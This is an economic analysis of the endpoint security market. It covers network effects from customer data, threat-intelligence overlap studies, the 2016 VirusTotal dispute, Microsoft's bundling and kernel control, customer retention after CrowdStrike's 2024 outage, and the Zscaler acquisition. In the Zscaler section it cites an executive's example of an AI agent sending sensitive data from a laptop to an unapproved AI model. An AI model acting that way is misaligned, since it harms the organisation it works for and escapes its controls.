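The gains also shrink as a vendor grows. Once an attack has hit ten victims, going from 2% to 20% of the market adds 71 percentage points to the vendor's chance of having seen it, but going from 20% to 40% adds only about 10. Market leaders still see more of the rarest attacks as they grow. When an attack has hit three victims, doubling a 20% share raises the chance from 49% to 78%.

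The assumption that victims are drawn at random often fails because attackers favor particular industries and countries, and vendors' customers cluster in them too. For example, if half of all organizations are large, and a vendor serves 40% of the large ones and none of the small ones, it has 20% of the market. It then has a 99% chance of seeing an attack that hits ten large organizations, but no chance of seeing one that hits ten small ones. If both kinds of attack are equally common, its average chance of seeing an attack is about 50%, well below the 89% in the table.

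A small vendor can also benefit when attacks cluster in one industry. If hospitals were 5% of all organizations, a specialist that served 40% of them would have only 2% of the market. But if attackers went from hospital to hospital, the specialist would be more likely to notice the attacks than a general vendor that served 20% of organizations in every industry.

Attackers may also choose victims by their defenses. A group that has tested its tools against Falcon and failed might go after companies that use something else, and then CrowdStrike would see fewer attacks than we would expect from its market share. The formula also fails if attackers change their files and addresses for every victim, because seeing one version may not help the vendor recognize the next.

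A vendor can also see an attack without recognizing it. Suppose a vendor serves a share s of organizations and recognizes a new attack with probability d each time it hits one of its customers. After k organizations have been hit, the chance that the vendor has recognized the attack at least once is 1 − (1 − sd)^k. After ten victims, a vendor that serves 20% of organizations but recognizes only one attack in ten has an 18% chance, the same as a vendor that serves 2% and recognizes every attack. In this formula, detection quality matters as much as market share, and a vendor's daily count of signals does not measure detection quality.

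### What comparisons of threat data have found

Security vendors rarely let outsiders compare their data. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compares two leading threat-intelligence services, which sell reports on attackers and lists of indicators, such as the fingerprints of malicious files and the internet addresses that attackers use. The researchers had access because one of them was an intern at an organization that subscribed to both services, and they had to keep the vendors anonymous. They collected 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018 and compared those for 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track.

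The two vendors listed few of the same indicators. The average overlap was 2.5% for file fingerprints, 2.8% for internet addresses and 4.0% for domain names, and the highest overlap for any one group was 21%. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first on average, although this average comes from only a few dozen cases.

Bouwman and colleagues quote Vincenzo Iozzo, a senior director at CrowdStrike, as saying that an attacker detected on one machine has to scrap all of its infrastructure. If so, detecting an attacker on one customer's machine protects everyone, including customers of rival vendors. But the month's delay suggests that a detection mainly benefits customers of the vendor that made it, which gives buyers a reason to choose the vendor with the larger pool of customers.

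But in a comparison of two vendors' feeds over several months in 2018, the larger feed had about ten times as many indicators as the smaller one and still included only 13% of the smaller feed's entries. The low overlap implies that both vendors were missing a lot and could have learned much more from additional data.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence. These users cared mostly about saving their analysts' time, so they liked short, carefully selected lists and seldom worried about missed threats. If endpoint buyers think the same way, a vendor with better coverage won't attract as many customers as the network-effect argument implies. IDC's survey suggests the opposite, though an endpoint buyer can more easily see whether a product blocked an attack than a subscriber can see what is missing from a list.

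*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared many more sources: 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and 8 feeds of malicious files. The largest file feed, from a sharing platform run by Facebook, contained 944,257 entries but had almost no overlap with the seven smaller feeds. Larger feeds were not always faster. One of the smallest lists of computers that scan the internet for weaknesses was as fast as several lists that added more than ten times as many addresses a day, and one of the largest lists of password-guessing computers was the slowest in its category. Size was also not strongly related to the rate of false alarms.

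Li and colleagues found better evidence that scale helps when they used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses that records attempts to contact them. Over three months it recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together contained less than 2% of them. Larger feeds covered more than smaller ones, and most feeds listed a scanner one to three days after the telescope first recorded it. Wider collection therefore detects more scanning, and detects it sooner. But scanning is indiscriminate, and a targeted intrusion at a law firm would never reach the telescope.

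Both studies compared lists of indicators, which leave out most of the behavioral records that EDR collects. A long list also doesn't imply a large customer base, and neither study tested whether vendors with more customers stop more attacks. A large customer base probably gives a vendor a real but limited advantage, mainly against attacks that have reached between a few and a few dozen organizations.

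That advantage is too small to explain the rise of Microsoft and CrowdStrike on its own. CrowdStrike overtook companies with more customers. Microsoft's signals come partly from billions of Windows devices, but Windows was already ubiquitous in 2019, when Microsoft had only 6% of modern endpoint sales. Its data may have helped it improve Defender after that, but doesn't explain well why its share rose when it did.

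### VirusTotal and the free-riding dispute

Vendors can also get data from each other. VirusTotal, a free service owned by Google, checks each uploaded file with dozens of companies' antivirus scanners and shows which ones flag it as malicious. Security companies could also retrieve these verdicts automatically, so a newcomer with few customers could use the verdicts of competitors that had millions.

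Some companies took other companies' verdicts from VirusTotal without contributing a scanner of their own. On May 4, 2016, VirusTotal announced that companies would have to add their scanner to its public service to keep receiving those verdicts (VirusTotal, 2016). New scanners also needed a certification or independent reviews that followed the best practices of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body.

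Established vendors had complained of free riding. Raimund Genes, chief technology officer of Trend Micro, said some smaller companies used VirusTotal's data instead of their own malware signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses*. The rule mostly affected "next-gen" companies, as Genes acknowledged in *All in for security*. Traditional antivirus companies had generally supplied their scanners all along. Sources told Reuters that CrowdStrike, Cylance and Palo Alto Networks would be among those affected, according to Arab News' *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data*. Andreas Marx, who ran the testing firm AV-TEST, predicted that companies that lost access would detect less malware.

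The newer companies disagreed. SentinelOne complained that the rule shut out companies like itself and noted suspicions that older vendors had orchestrated it, but also called the change a "non-event" for its business. Palo Alto Networks (2016) said its customers would see no effect because it could still get the files from VirusTotal. It had lost only the other companies' verdicts. Both sides' statements are hard to take at face value, because a newer company that admitted needing its rivals' verdicts would have undermined its own marketing, and the older vendors had an interest in describing their new competitors as freeloaders.

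CrowdStrike contributed its machine-learning scanner on August 25, less than four months after the announcement, according to CrowdStrike (2016). The company now promotes its own data as a network effect, but it evidently thought then that access to the shared pool, or the publicity from joining it, was worth letting the public use its scanner. Reuters' *CrowdStrike, other cybersecurity firms rejoining industry cooperative* reported that SentinelOne and Cylance stayed out, and Cylance's chief executive said that leaving had not affected the company at all. But by July 2017 Cylance was joining too, under an arrangement for independent testing that VirusTotal (2017) described. The wider dispute also eased, and at least four of the newer companies joined AMTSO, according to SecurityWeek's *Endpoint Security Wars*.

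VirusTotal replaces only part of the data that a large EDR vendor collects. SentinelOne told Reuters that the service had no way to include its behavior-based detection. Most of CrowdStrike's detections now involve no malware, so there may be no malicious file to upload. Shared file verdicts were therefore a better substitute for customer data in the antivirus era than they are today.

Pools can still turn up information that existing services lack. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a community of volunteers who shared threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing services already knew about only 25.1% of the pandemic-related domains when the community listed them, compared with 58.4% of all the domains on its blocklist.

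However, few companies share what they find. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, sent harmless but suspicious-looking programs to 30 security vendors. Each program contacted a unique web address when someone ran it, so the researchers could follow it from company to company. About 67% of the vendors analyzed their program, but only 17% shared what they had extracted, and antivirus companies generally received more than they passed on. Much of the sharing went through four vendors, and delays ranged from hours to days. Because the team used free submission pages, the results may not reflect what vendors share under private contracts. Still, they suggest that free riding continued after the 2016 dispute.

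### When forced sharing weakens competition

If voluntary pools attract too little data, a regulator could order the largest vendors to share theirs. Hagiu and Wright find that forced sharing can leave customers worse off, because an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to compete for customers.

Suppose an incumbent's product is worth 10 to customers after subtracting production costs. An entrant's product is worth 5 today but will be worth 15 once the entrant has learned from one period of sales. Without forced sharing, the entrant discounts heavily to win the first period because later profits will repay the loss. It has to beat the incumbent's best offer, so customers get a benefit of 10.

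Now suppose both firms know the incumbent must hand over its data at the end of the first period. The entrant will get the data whether it sells anything or not, so it stops discounting and offers customers a benefit of only 5. The incumbent can beat that offer while keeping a large profit. From the second period on, the entrant has the data and wins, and customers get 10, as they would have without the policy. The policy therefore leaves customers 5 worse off in the first period and no better off afterwards.

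The effect of forced data sharing on customers depends on the strength of the entrant's product. If the product is so weak that the entrant would never have offered a discount, customers lose no discount, and the shared data makes the entrant a stronger competitor. If the product is strong enough to win immediately without a discount, sharing changes nothing for customers. Customers are harmed between these extremes. This happens in a wider range of cases when products learn only within each customer than when they learn only across customers, because firms whose products learn within each customer compete harder without sharing. In the model, forced sharing never reduces the combined benefit to customers and firms, even when customers lose.

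VirusTotal's rule avoids some of this problem by requiring a company to have a working scanner before it can see anyone else's verdicts, so newcomers still have a reason to collect data and develop their own detection. But the rule excludes companies that have nothing to contribute yet, and in 2016 it also excluded SentinelOne, whose product VirusTotal's system could not accommodate.

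## Platforms, add-on products and control of the operating system

Pooled customer data explains only part of the rise of CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Both companies sell much more than endpoint security, and it is easier to sell a second product to a customer who already has the first. The industry calls such companies platforms, a word that covers several advantages. A vendor might attract outside developers, whose apps then attract more customers. It might build many products on one sensor, include security in a license that companies buy for other reasons, or own the operating system on which its rivals' products run.

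Any of these could also make customers reluctant to leave. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows machines around the world, and the customers' response gives some idea of how hard it is to leave.

### Marketplaces for outside apps

A smartphone platform with more users attracts more app developers, whose apps attract more users. Economists call this an indirect network effect, because users benefit from each other only through the developers they attract. CrowdStrike tried to create something similar in 2019, when it opened a store for apps that outside companies build on its Falcon sensor and data. A startup that looks for employees leaking documents, for example, could use telemetry the sensor already collects instead of persuading each customer to install another program. The company now has a wider CrowdStrike Marketplace, which sells its own and its partners' products,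 and Falcon Foundry, which lets customers build apps without writing code.

There is little sign that customers choose Falcon for its outside apps. In its annual report, CrowdStrike counts its own modules but describes the marketplace without saying how many apps it offers. The revenue statement has only two lines, subscriptions and professional services, so it doesn't show what outside apps earn. The report lists eight things the company competes on, including working with other companies' products but not the choice of outside apps. If the marketplace were winning many customers, CrowdStrike would have good reason to tell investors.

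Developers also have little reason to support only one vendor. An app that works only with Falcon is useless to companies that run Defender or SentinelOne, and no vendor has even a third of the market. If most developers support all the large vendors, the apps don't give customers a reason to prefer the largest.

CrowdStrike's partnership with Zscaler, which it now plans to buy, shows how far such cooperation can go. The two companies had more than 2,000 customers in common and had connected their products in 16 ways, according to *CrowdStrike's Zscaler deal is a $44B vote for platformization* (Kerravala, 2026). Kerravala, an industry analyst, considers the partnership the best case for combining specialists' products and sees the merger as evidence that even this wasn't enough. Zscaler's chief executive, Jay Chaudhry, told analysts that "there's only so much you can do" as partners. He was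 selling his company at the time, and the shared customers had evidently found the combination worth buying. But if he is right, outside apps are a poor substitute for a vendor's own products, which makes a strong indirect network effect even less likely.

The largest marketplaces that sell CrowdStrike's Falcon belong to other companies. CrowdStrike sells it through the Amazon Web Services and Google marketplaces, and planned to add Microsoft's in its 2027 fiscal year, which began in February 2026. If companies start to prefer buying security where they buy cloud computing, the cloud companies will benefit most, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike's biggest rival.

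An app that a bank builds on Foundry for its own use attracts no other customers. But the bank would have to rebuild the app if it changed vendors, so Foundry creates a switching cost.

### One sensor, 33 modules

Economies of scope exist when one company can make several products more cheaply than separate companies could make one each. In endpoint security, they come from the sensor. In a hypothetical example, collecting data from a laptop costs $5 a year and searching it for outdated software costs another $3. A specialist that only looks for outdated software has to recover the full $8, while a vendor that already collects the data for EDR has to recover only $3. The customer also avoids installing a second program that might slow the laptop down.

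CrowdStrike calls this approach "collect once" and had 33 modules by March 2026. One of them, Falcon Discover, uses sensor data to list a customer's devices and track its software licenses. Existing customers can try new modules from inside the product. According to a summary by the investor site Statementdog, managers said on CrowdStrike's December 2025 earnings call that every customer already had the company's log-analysis product switched on and only needed to buy a license. A vendor that specializes in log analysis has to win a contract and connect its product to the customer's systems before it can show what the product does.

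CrowdStrike's customers have been adding modules. At the end of July 2026, 51% used six or more, 35% used seven or more and 26% used eight or more, according to the company's *Current Report* (2026). The share using six or more was 39% in January 2023. But about half of customers still use five or fewer of the 33 modules. The number of modules is also a rough measure of how much customers rely on CrowdStrike, because the company decides what counts as a separate module. Some customers received extra modules as compensation for the 2024 outage, so not every module in these figures reflects a decision to buy.

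A newer type of contract, Falcon Flex, makes adding modules easier still. Customers commit to spending a certain amount and then choose modules as they need them. In October 2025, Flex customers accounted for $1.35 billion of CrowdStrike's annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its subscription contracts, according to CrowdStrike (2025). That was 27% of the total, and by July 2026 their share had reached 39%, or $2.29 billion of $5.84 billion. These amounts include everything Flex customers spend, so they don't show how much Flex itself added.

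Suppose a customer has committed to spend $500,000 but has found uses for only $400,000. A $50,000 module seems free because it doesn't increase the customer's bill, while a specialist's product would cost extra. This pressure on specialists may not last, since CrowdStrike warns that customers who can't use everything they have bought may renew for less.

Reusing data also has costs. CrowdStrike has to store additional data for some new modules, and it spends heavily on developing them. Its research and development spending rose by 29% in the year to January 2026, while its revenue grew by 22%. The gross margin on subscriptions stayed at 78%. Economies of scope may have kept that margin from falling, but the company still lost $162.5 million that year, partly because of costs from the outage.

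Like CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks can build several products on one sensor, so economies of scope help broad vendors against specialists more than they help CrowdStrike against other broad vendors. A narrow product line may therefore be a serious handicap. But a wide one doesn't guarantee a large market share, since Symantec and McAfee also sold wide ranges of security products and still lost their lead.

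### When Defender costs nothing extra

Microsoft can add security to products that almost every large company already buys. Microsoft 365 E5, a more expensive version of the E3 subscription, includes the full version of Defender for Endpoint along with other security, compliance and telephone features.

Suppose a company already pays for E5, so it can use Defender at no extra charge, though it still has to set it up and run it. In this example, which uses invented figures, Defender is worth $80 per employee per year to the company, while a rival's better product is worth $100 and costs $60. The company uses Defender because switching would mean paying $60 for protection worth only $20 more. The rival would have to charge less than $20 to win the sale, even though a company without Defender would pay $60.

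Bundling also affects companies that haven't upgraded yet. Suppose the upgrade from E3 to E5 costs $200 per employee, and everything in it except Defender is worth $180. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table leaves out the basic version of Defender that comes with E3.

| Choice | Value | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on E3 and buy the rival's product | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Upgrade to E5 and use Defender | $260 | $200 | $60 |
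| Upgrade to E5 and also buy the rival's product | $280 | $260 | $20 |
| If Microsoft sold the parts separately: upgrade without Defender for $140 and buy the rival's product | $280 | $200 | $80 |

The company upgrades and uses Defender. The rival could keep the company on E3 only by charging less than $40. In the last row, Microsoft charges $140 for the other features and would charge $60 for Defender, so its full package still costs $200. The company can now choose the better security product, and its net benefit is $80 instead of $60. Under the bundle, the rival loses a sale and the customer is $20 worse off.

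A large enough discount would make the customer better off buying the full upgrade. If Microsoft charged $170 for it, the customer would get a net benefit of $90, more than it could get by buying the parts separately. Microsoft may well have lower costs than its rivals, because it doesn't need a separate sales effort for Defender. Customers could still lose later if the discount drove rivals out of the market and Microsoft then raised its prices.

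Microsoft's market share fits the bundling explanation fairly well. It rose sharply in 2022, when Microsoft added basic Defender to E3. It was much lower in server security, which companies have to buy separately because E5 doesn't cover servers. However, Microsoft was also improving Defender during this period, and many servers run Linux, so neither fact is conclusive.

Bundling can't explain CrowdStrike's growth, because CrowdStrike had to compete against bundled products. Presumably some of its customers already had Defender in their Microsoft subscriptions and paid for Falcon anyway, so Falcon must have been worth considerably more to them than Defender. CrowdStrike still tells investors that larger competitors can build security into existing products "in a manner that discourages users from purchasing our platform". It also warns that companies may accept a more limited product to avoid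 adding another vendor. This preference for fewer vendors also helps CrowdStrike's own modules when they compete with specialists.

### Complaints and the American investigation

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in 2024. Competitors had complained about Microsoft's license terms and bundling, and part of the inquiry concerned Entra ID, which checks users' identities when they log in to cloud software, Fortune (2024) reported. According to ProPublica, identity tools often lead customers to buy Microsoft's other cloud services.

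In one example, Microsoft gave federal agencies free, temporary upgrades to licenses with advanced security features. ProPublica reported that many agencies signed long-term contracts when the trials ended, and that competing security and cloud companies lost business. Microsoft has replied that it was responding to an urgent government request for better security and that agencies remained free to choose other vendors. Both accounts can be true. An agency may be free to leave after spending a year setting up Defender and training its staff, but a rival then has to offer enough to make up for repeating that work.

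The investigation continued after the change of administration. Most of the questions the FTC sent Microsoft concerned licensing, especially for its cloud business, and about a third concerned AI, according to Fortune (2025). In early 2026 the agency sent legally binding requests for information to at least six of Microsoft's competitors. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* reported that the requests covered the bundling of AI, security and identity software with Windows and Office. The agency is also examining whether bundling makes it harder for companies to switch vendors, according to Plumb's *FTC expands antitrust probe into Microsoft's cloud, AI, and software bundling practices*.

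An investigation does not establish that Microsoft broke the law, and Microsoft's competitors would benefit if Defender became more expensive. The FTC can demand internal documents about prices and lost sales, which could show whether agencies and companies chose Defender for its quality or because another product would have cost extra.

### Control of Windows

Microsoft's rivals also depend on it for access to Windows. Much of their software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sensor there can start early, monitor almost all activity and resist an attacker's attempts to switch it off. But a serious error in the kernel crashes the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program. The CrowdStrike outage was so disruptive because CrowdStrike's sensor runs partly in the kernel.

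Microsoft first tried to close the kernel to other companies in 2006, with Windows Vista, but security vendors and regulators objected (The Verge, 2024). In 2009, while the European Commission was settling a browser competition case, Microsoft also promised to give rival security products access to the Windows interfaces that its own security products use. The Commission treated this undertaking as informal but made the browser commitments legally binding. After the 2024 outage, Microsoft said the undertaking prevented it from closing Windows as tightly as Apple has closed its own operating system.

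The undertaking calls for equal access, not a permanent right to the kernel. Microsoft would breach it by removing rivals from the kernel while Defender stayed. But it could probably close the kernel and still comply if it moved Defender out too and gave rivals the same replacement for kernel access.

In September 2024 Microsoft held a one-day meeting with EDR vendors at its headquarters on ways for security products to work outside the kernel, according to SecurityWeek. In June 2025 it announced a private preview of a Windows platform for this, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET and Trend Micro worked with Microsoft on the design, according to Winaero's *Microsoft Moves Antivirus and EDR Apps Out of Windows Kernel*.

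The first version was far from a full replacement for kernel access. David Weston, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the work, called it a minimum viable product in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, and vendors could choose whether to use it. BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access* noted that nobody had clearly committed to moving security products out of the kernel completely. In March 2026 the annual report of CrowdStrike, Microsoft's main rival, still described a sensor that runs partly in the kernel, so Microsoft's plan has not yet removed that access. It is not yet clear whether the new system can replace it.

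Vendors disagree about whether Microsoft should restrict their access to the Windows kernel. Joe Levy, chief executive of Sophos, welcomed the 2024 discussions, although Microsoft supplied his statement to the press. BornCity noted that Sophos was not among the vendors Microsoft quoted in support of the 2025 plan. ThreatDown objected in *Microsoft might kick security vendors out of the Windows kernel* that less kernel access could make security products less effective. ThreatDown sells such products, but its objection is plausible because a sensor can't detect an attack from activity it can't monitor.

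A reliable interface outside the kernel could increase or reduce competition. Kernel software is difficult to write and dangerous to get wrong, so the interface could make it easier for small companies to enter the market. But Microsoft would decide which events it reports. If every vendor received the same events, a company that now stands out by collecting better data would lose some of that advantage, and customers would have less reason to pay extra for a product other than Defender. In CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows*, John Snyder, who runs a company that sells Microsoft products, said that strong enough Microsoft tools could reduce the need for other companies' EDR.

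Microsoft also sets rules for its competitors through the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its program for security vendors whose products work with Windows. Members have to release updates gradually so that a faulty one affects fewer machines. The rule makes sense after the outage, but it also gives Microsoft a say in how quickly its competitors can respond to new attacks. Weston acknowledged to CRN that Microsoft competes with these companies, but said that it was "in our best interest overall to make them successful". Customers who want a choice of security products are probably more willing to stay with Windows, so Microsoft has a reason to keep its rivals in business, though that reason weakens as it earns more from selling security itself.

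Owning Windows also gives Microsoft an advantage in distribution. Until 2026 it delivered updates to Defender's EDR sensor as part of its monthly Windows security updates. In June it told customers that it was moving these sensor updates to Microsoft Update, its wider update service, starting with Windows 10 (Microsoft, 2026). Customers who already use that service don't have to do anything. Rivals can also update their sensors automatically, but only after the customer has chosen and installed them.

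So far, control of Windows explains less of the market than bundling does. Owning Windows hadn't made Microsoft a leading endpoint vendor by 2019, and CrowdStrike grew quickly while depending on Windows. Control of Windows matters more as a future risk, because Microsoft could use it to weaken a rival that customers would otherwise prefer.

### What customers did after the outage

Replacing an endpoint security product takes a lot of work. The customer has to install a new sensor on every device, retrain its analysts and tune the new product to recognize unusual but harmless activity. The customer may also have to replace several modules at once. Kerravala says that security teams often follow the rule "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". CrowdStrike's product failed very visibly in July 2024, and competitors soon tried to win over its customers, so those who wanted to leave had alternatives.

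CrowdStrike reports that some customers canceled contracts, declined to renew or put off purchases after the outage. The company added a net $265 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) in the quarter to October 2025, 73% more than a year earlier. That implies it added about $153 million in the same quarter of 2024, the first full quarter after the outage. This was roughly 25% below the quarterly average for that fiscal year, even though the quarter fell in the second half of the year, when CrowdStrike normally adds more.

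The company then recovered. In the quarter to April 2026, it added 32% more ARR than in the same quarter a year earlier, according to CrowdStrike (2026), and in the quarter to July it added 51% more. In the quarter to October it added $419 million, up 58%, and total ARR reached $6.26 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). The weak results of 2024 made the growth in late 2025 look stronger than it was, but they can't explain the growth in 2026.

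A vendor can have high net retention even when many customers leave, because net retention counts added spending by existing customers as well as lost revenue. Gross retention counts only the lost revenue. Suppose 100 customers each pay $100. If ten leave and the other 90 spend 25% more, gross retention is 90% and net retention is 112.5%.

CrowdStrike's net retention was 112% in January 2025 and 115% a year later. The company describes its gross retention after the outage as high, and reported that both rates rose in the quarter to July 2026. Customers evidently did not leave in large numbers. High switching costs could explain this, but so could contracts, concessions and the quality of the product.

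Contracts delayed some of the decisions. CrowdStrike's subscriptions generally last from one to three years, and most customers sign for more than one year. If the end dates were spread evenly when the outage happened, a third of three-year contracts would have ended each year. The table shows what share of contracts would have come up for renewal by later dates on that assumption.

| Contract length | By January 2025 | By January 2026 | By October 2026 |
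|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Two years | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Three years | 17% | 50% | 75% |

Retention in January 2025 was therefore a poor measure of how many customers wanted to leave. The results from late 2026 are a better one, because most customers should have had to decide whether to renew by then. But CrowdStrike gave some customers longer subscriptions as compensation, which postponed their decisions. Lost revenue can also show up late in its ARR, because the company assumes that contracts ending within the next year will renew, and keeps counting expired ones while it is negotiating renewals.

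The compensation also included discounts, additional modules and flexible payment terms. These concessions held down what customers paid at first but may have increased it later. If a customer that pays $100 receives a $20 module free for a year and then pays to keep it, its spending rises to $120, and CrowdStrike records the increase as growth. According to Statementdog's summary, managers said the packages had helped move customers to Flex. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributes the latest quarter's jump in new ARR to customers consolidating their purchases through Flex.

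The retention rates also give a rough split of ARR growth between existing and new customers. CrowdStrike began its 2026 fiscal year with $4.24 billion in ARR, so net retention of 115% means existing customers added about $640 million. Total ARR rose by $1.01 billion, which leaves about $370 million from new customers. The same calculation for the previous year gives about $410 million from existing customers and $390 million from new ones. Rounding in the retention rates could shift these figures by about $20 million either way. In the first full fiscal year after the outage, CrowdStrike grew faster because existing customers spent more, while sales to new customers hardly changed.

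Customers who stayed with CrowdStrike only because switching was difficult would have had little reason to buy so much more from it, unless Flex and the free modules account for most of the increase. Switching costs are an even weaker explanation for new customers, who had to give up another product to adopt Falcon. CrowdStrike reported record sales to new customers in the quarter to July 2026. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, credited "the Mythos moment", the alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which increased demand for security in general. But those buyers could have chosen another vendor, and many chose CrowdStrike even though they must have known about its outage.

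Product quality and strong demand therefore probably explain a good part of the recovery. Switching costs likely helped in the first year, when many customers were still under contract and CrowdStrike was offering them incentives to stay. The outage was also a limited test of customers' loyalty. Falcon stopped computers from working, but this was not evidence that it failed to catch attackers, which is what customers pay for.

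## Acquisitions in endpoint security and in AI oversight

Large security vendors also grow by buying other companies. In November 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, a network security vendor, for about $43.9 billion in stock. *CrowdStrike-Zscaler deal reshapes cybersecurity market* (Eddy and Walker, 2026) describes the deal as the largest cybersecurity acquisition on record, ahead of Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz. Earlier that month, CrowdStrike had announced that it was buying two makers of AI oversight tools. The effect of such deals on concentration depends on what the buyer and the acquired company sell and whether they would otherwise have competed.

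### Rivals, neighbors and startups

Buying a direct rival immediately raises the HHI by twice the product of the two market shares. The merged company also has less reason to keep prices low, because some customers who leave one of its products will switch to the other.

Buying a company in a nearby market adds nothing to the HHI of either market. The buyer may still gain power over customers later, by bundling the two products or by making one of them work badly with competitors' products. But such a merger can also lower prices. Suppose every customer needs both an endpoint product and a network product, only one company sells each, and supplying them costs nothing. The number of customers who buy is 120 minus the combined price in dollars. Two separate companies would each charge $40, so 40 customers would pay $80. A merged company would charge $60 for the pair and sell to 60 customers,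 raising combined profit from $3,200 to $3,600. Each separate company sets its price too high because it ignores the sales the other loses as a result. In the real market, competition already limits both prices, so the saving from a merger would be smaller.

In most of the largest recent security deals, the target is not mainly an endpoint vendor. Globes' *Should CrowdStrike-Zscaler merger alarm Israel's cyber firms?* (2026) lists six such deals, together worth more than $140 billion. The targets specialize in cloud security (Wiz), log analysis (Splunk), identity (CyberArk), connected devices (Armis), data protection (Varonis) and networks (Zscaler).

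Buying a startup that might have become a rival is harder to assess. If a vendor with 18% of sales buys one with 1%, the HHI rises by only 36 points, but the startup might have grown. A startup can also be worth more to an established competitor than to anyone else. Suppose a vendor earns $100 million a year but would earn only $70 million if a startup became a serious competitor, and the startup would earn $15 million. The vendor can pay up to $30 million a year to avoid the competition, and the startup's owners should accept anything above $15 million. Both sides gain from the sale even if the vendor never uses the product, and customers lose the lower prices that competition would have brought. A buyer without a competing product has no profits to protect, so it would pay more than $15 million a year only if it could earn more from the product than the startup could.

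Buyers sometimes shut down what they buy. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the drug-company acquisitions they studied served to end a competing project. Security vendors usually say they will keep the product and build it into their own. A more likely loss is that the buyer stops developing its own version, so customers get one product where they would have had two.

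### Endpoint companies that changed owners

Three well-known endpoint vendors changed owners between 2019 and 2021. Broadcom, which mainly made computer chips, bought Symantec's corporate security business for $10.7 billion in 2019. The same year, VMware, whose software runs several virtual computers on one machine, bought the EDR specialist Carbon Black for $2.1 billion. Neither of these two buyers was a significant endpoint vendor, so these deals hardly affected the HHI.

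The merger that formed Trellix did combine competitors. In 2021 the private equity firm Symphony Technology Group bought McAfee's corporate business for $4 billion and FireEye's products business for $1.2 billion, then merged them. If McAfee had 9% of sales at the time and FireEye had 2%, the merger added 36 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

Later losses of market share outweighed any such increase. In IDC's modern endpoint figures, McAfee alone contributed 104 points to the HHI in 2019, while all of Trellix contributed only 45 in 2022. Symantec's contribution fell from 106 points to 8 over the same years.

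The takeovers may have contributed to Symantec's and McAfee's decline, since Broadcom gave Symantec's smaller customers less attention. But owners often sell businesses that are already struggling, and both companies faced competition from newer EDR products, so some of the decline would probably have happened under any owner. Carbon Black changed hands again when Broadcom bought its owner, VMware, in 2023. Broadcom planned to sell Carbon Black but instead combined it with Symantec in 2024, when Symantec's market share was already small.

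Microsoft and CrowdStrike took the lead without buying a large endpoint rival, so purchases of direct competitors explain very little of the market's concentration since 2020. Takeovers may have contributed indirectly by prompting customers to look for a new vendor.

CrowdStrike has mostly bought companies in markets close to endpoint security. Globes names the Israeli companies Bionic, Flow Security and Adaptive Shield. In January 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it would buy Seraphic, which protects web browsers, and combine it with technology from SGNL, an identity security company it was also buying. It planned to pay for SGNL mostly in cash. These purchases give CrowdStrike more modules to offer its existing customers, so they help it grow, but they aren't mergers between endpoint vendors.

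### CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Zscaler

CrowdStrike's software monitors what happens on a device or in a cloud application, and Zscaler's software controls what users and programs can connect to. Zscaler's approach, called zero trust, is to check whether each user or program may use a particular resource instead of trusting everything inside the company network (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*).

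The companies present AI agents as the main reason to merge now. *5 Things To Know On CrowdStrike's 'Watershed' Zscaler Acquisition Deal* (Alspach, 2026) reports an example Kurtz gave analysts, in which an AI agent takes sensitive data from a laptop and sends it to an unapproved AI model. Falcon would detect the activity on the laptop, and Zscaler would track where the data was going. The merged company's software would then stop the agent and cut its network connection with a single decision.

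Kurtz also argued that attackers exploit the gaps between different companies' products. Kerravala agrees, and says that a vendor with data from only the device or only the network misses half of what an AI agent does. He adds that AI lets attackers get through the gaps faster than security teams can close them.

The argument is plausible, but a merger won't close the gaps by itself. CrowdStrike and Zscaler already have connected products and more than 2,000 shared customers, yet Kerravala expects significant integration work before the two become one platform. By his standard, a real platform needs one set of data and one set of rules, so that a detection on a laptop automatically changes what the network allows. The two companies could have automated some of those responses without merging. Kurtz replies that a single company can also combine its data, development plans and contracts, which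 partners have less reason to share.

Zscaler's shareholders would receive CrowdStrike stock worth about $260.41 per share, a premium of about 34% over the previous closing price. The premium makes up roughly $11 billion of the $43.9 billion price. Otto reports that the deal would give CrowdStrike access to about 8,000 Zscaler customers that don't yet buy from it. To cover the whole premium through sales to those customers alone, CrowdStrike would need about $1.4 million of extra profit from each, in today's money. CrowdStrike also expects to sell Zscaler's products to its own customers and may cut costs, so the premium doesn't show that CrowdStrike is counting on weaker competition.

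The companies expect to close the deal between August 1, 2027, and January 31, 2028. They still need approval from regulators and Zscaler's shareholders.

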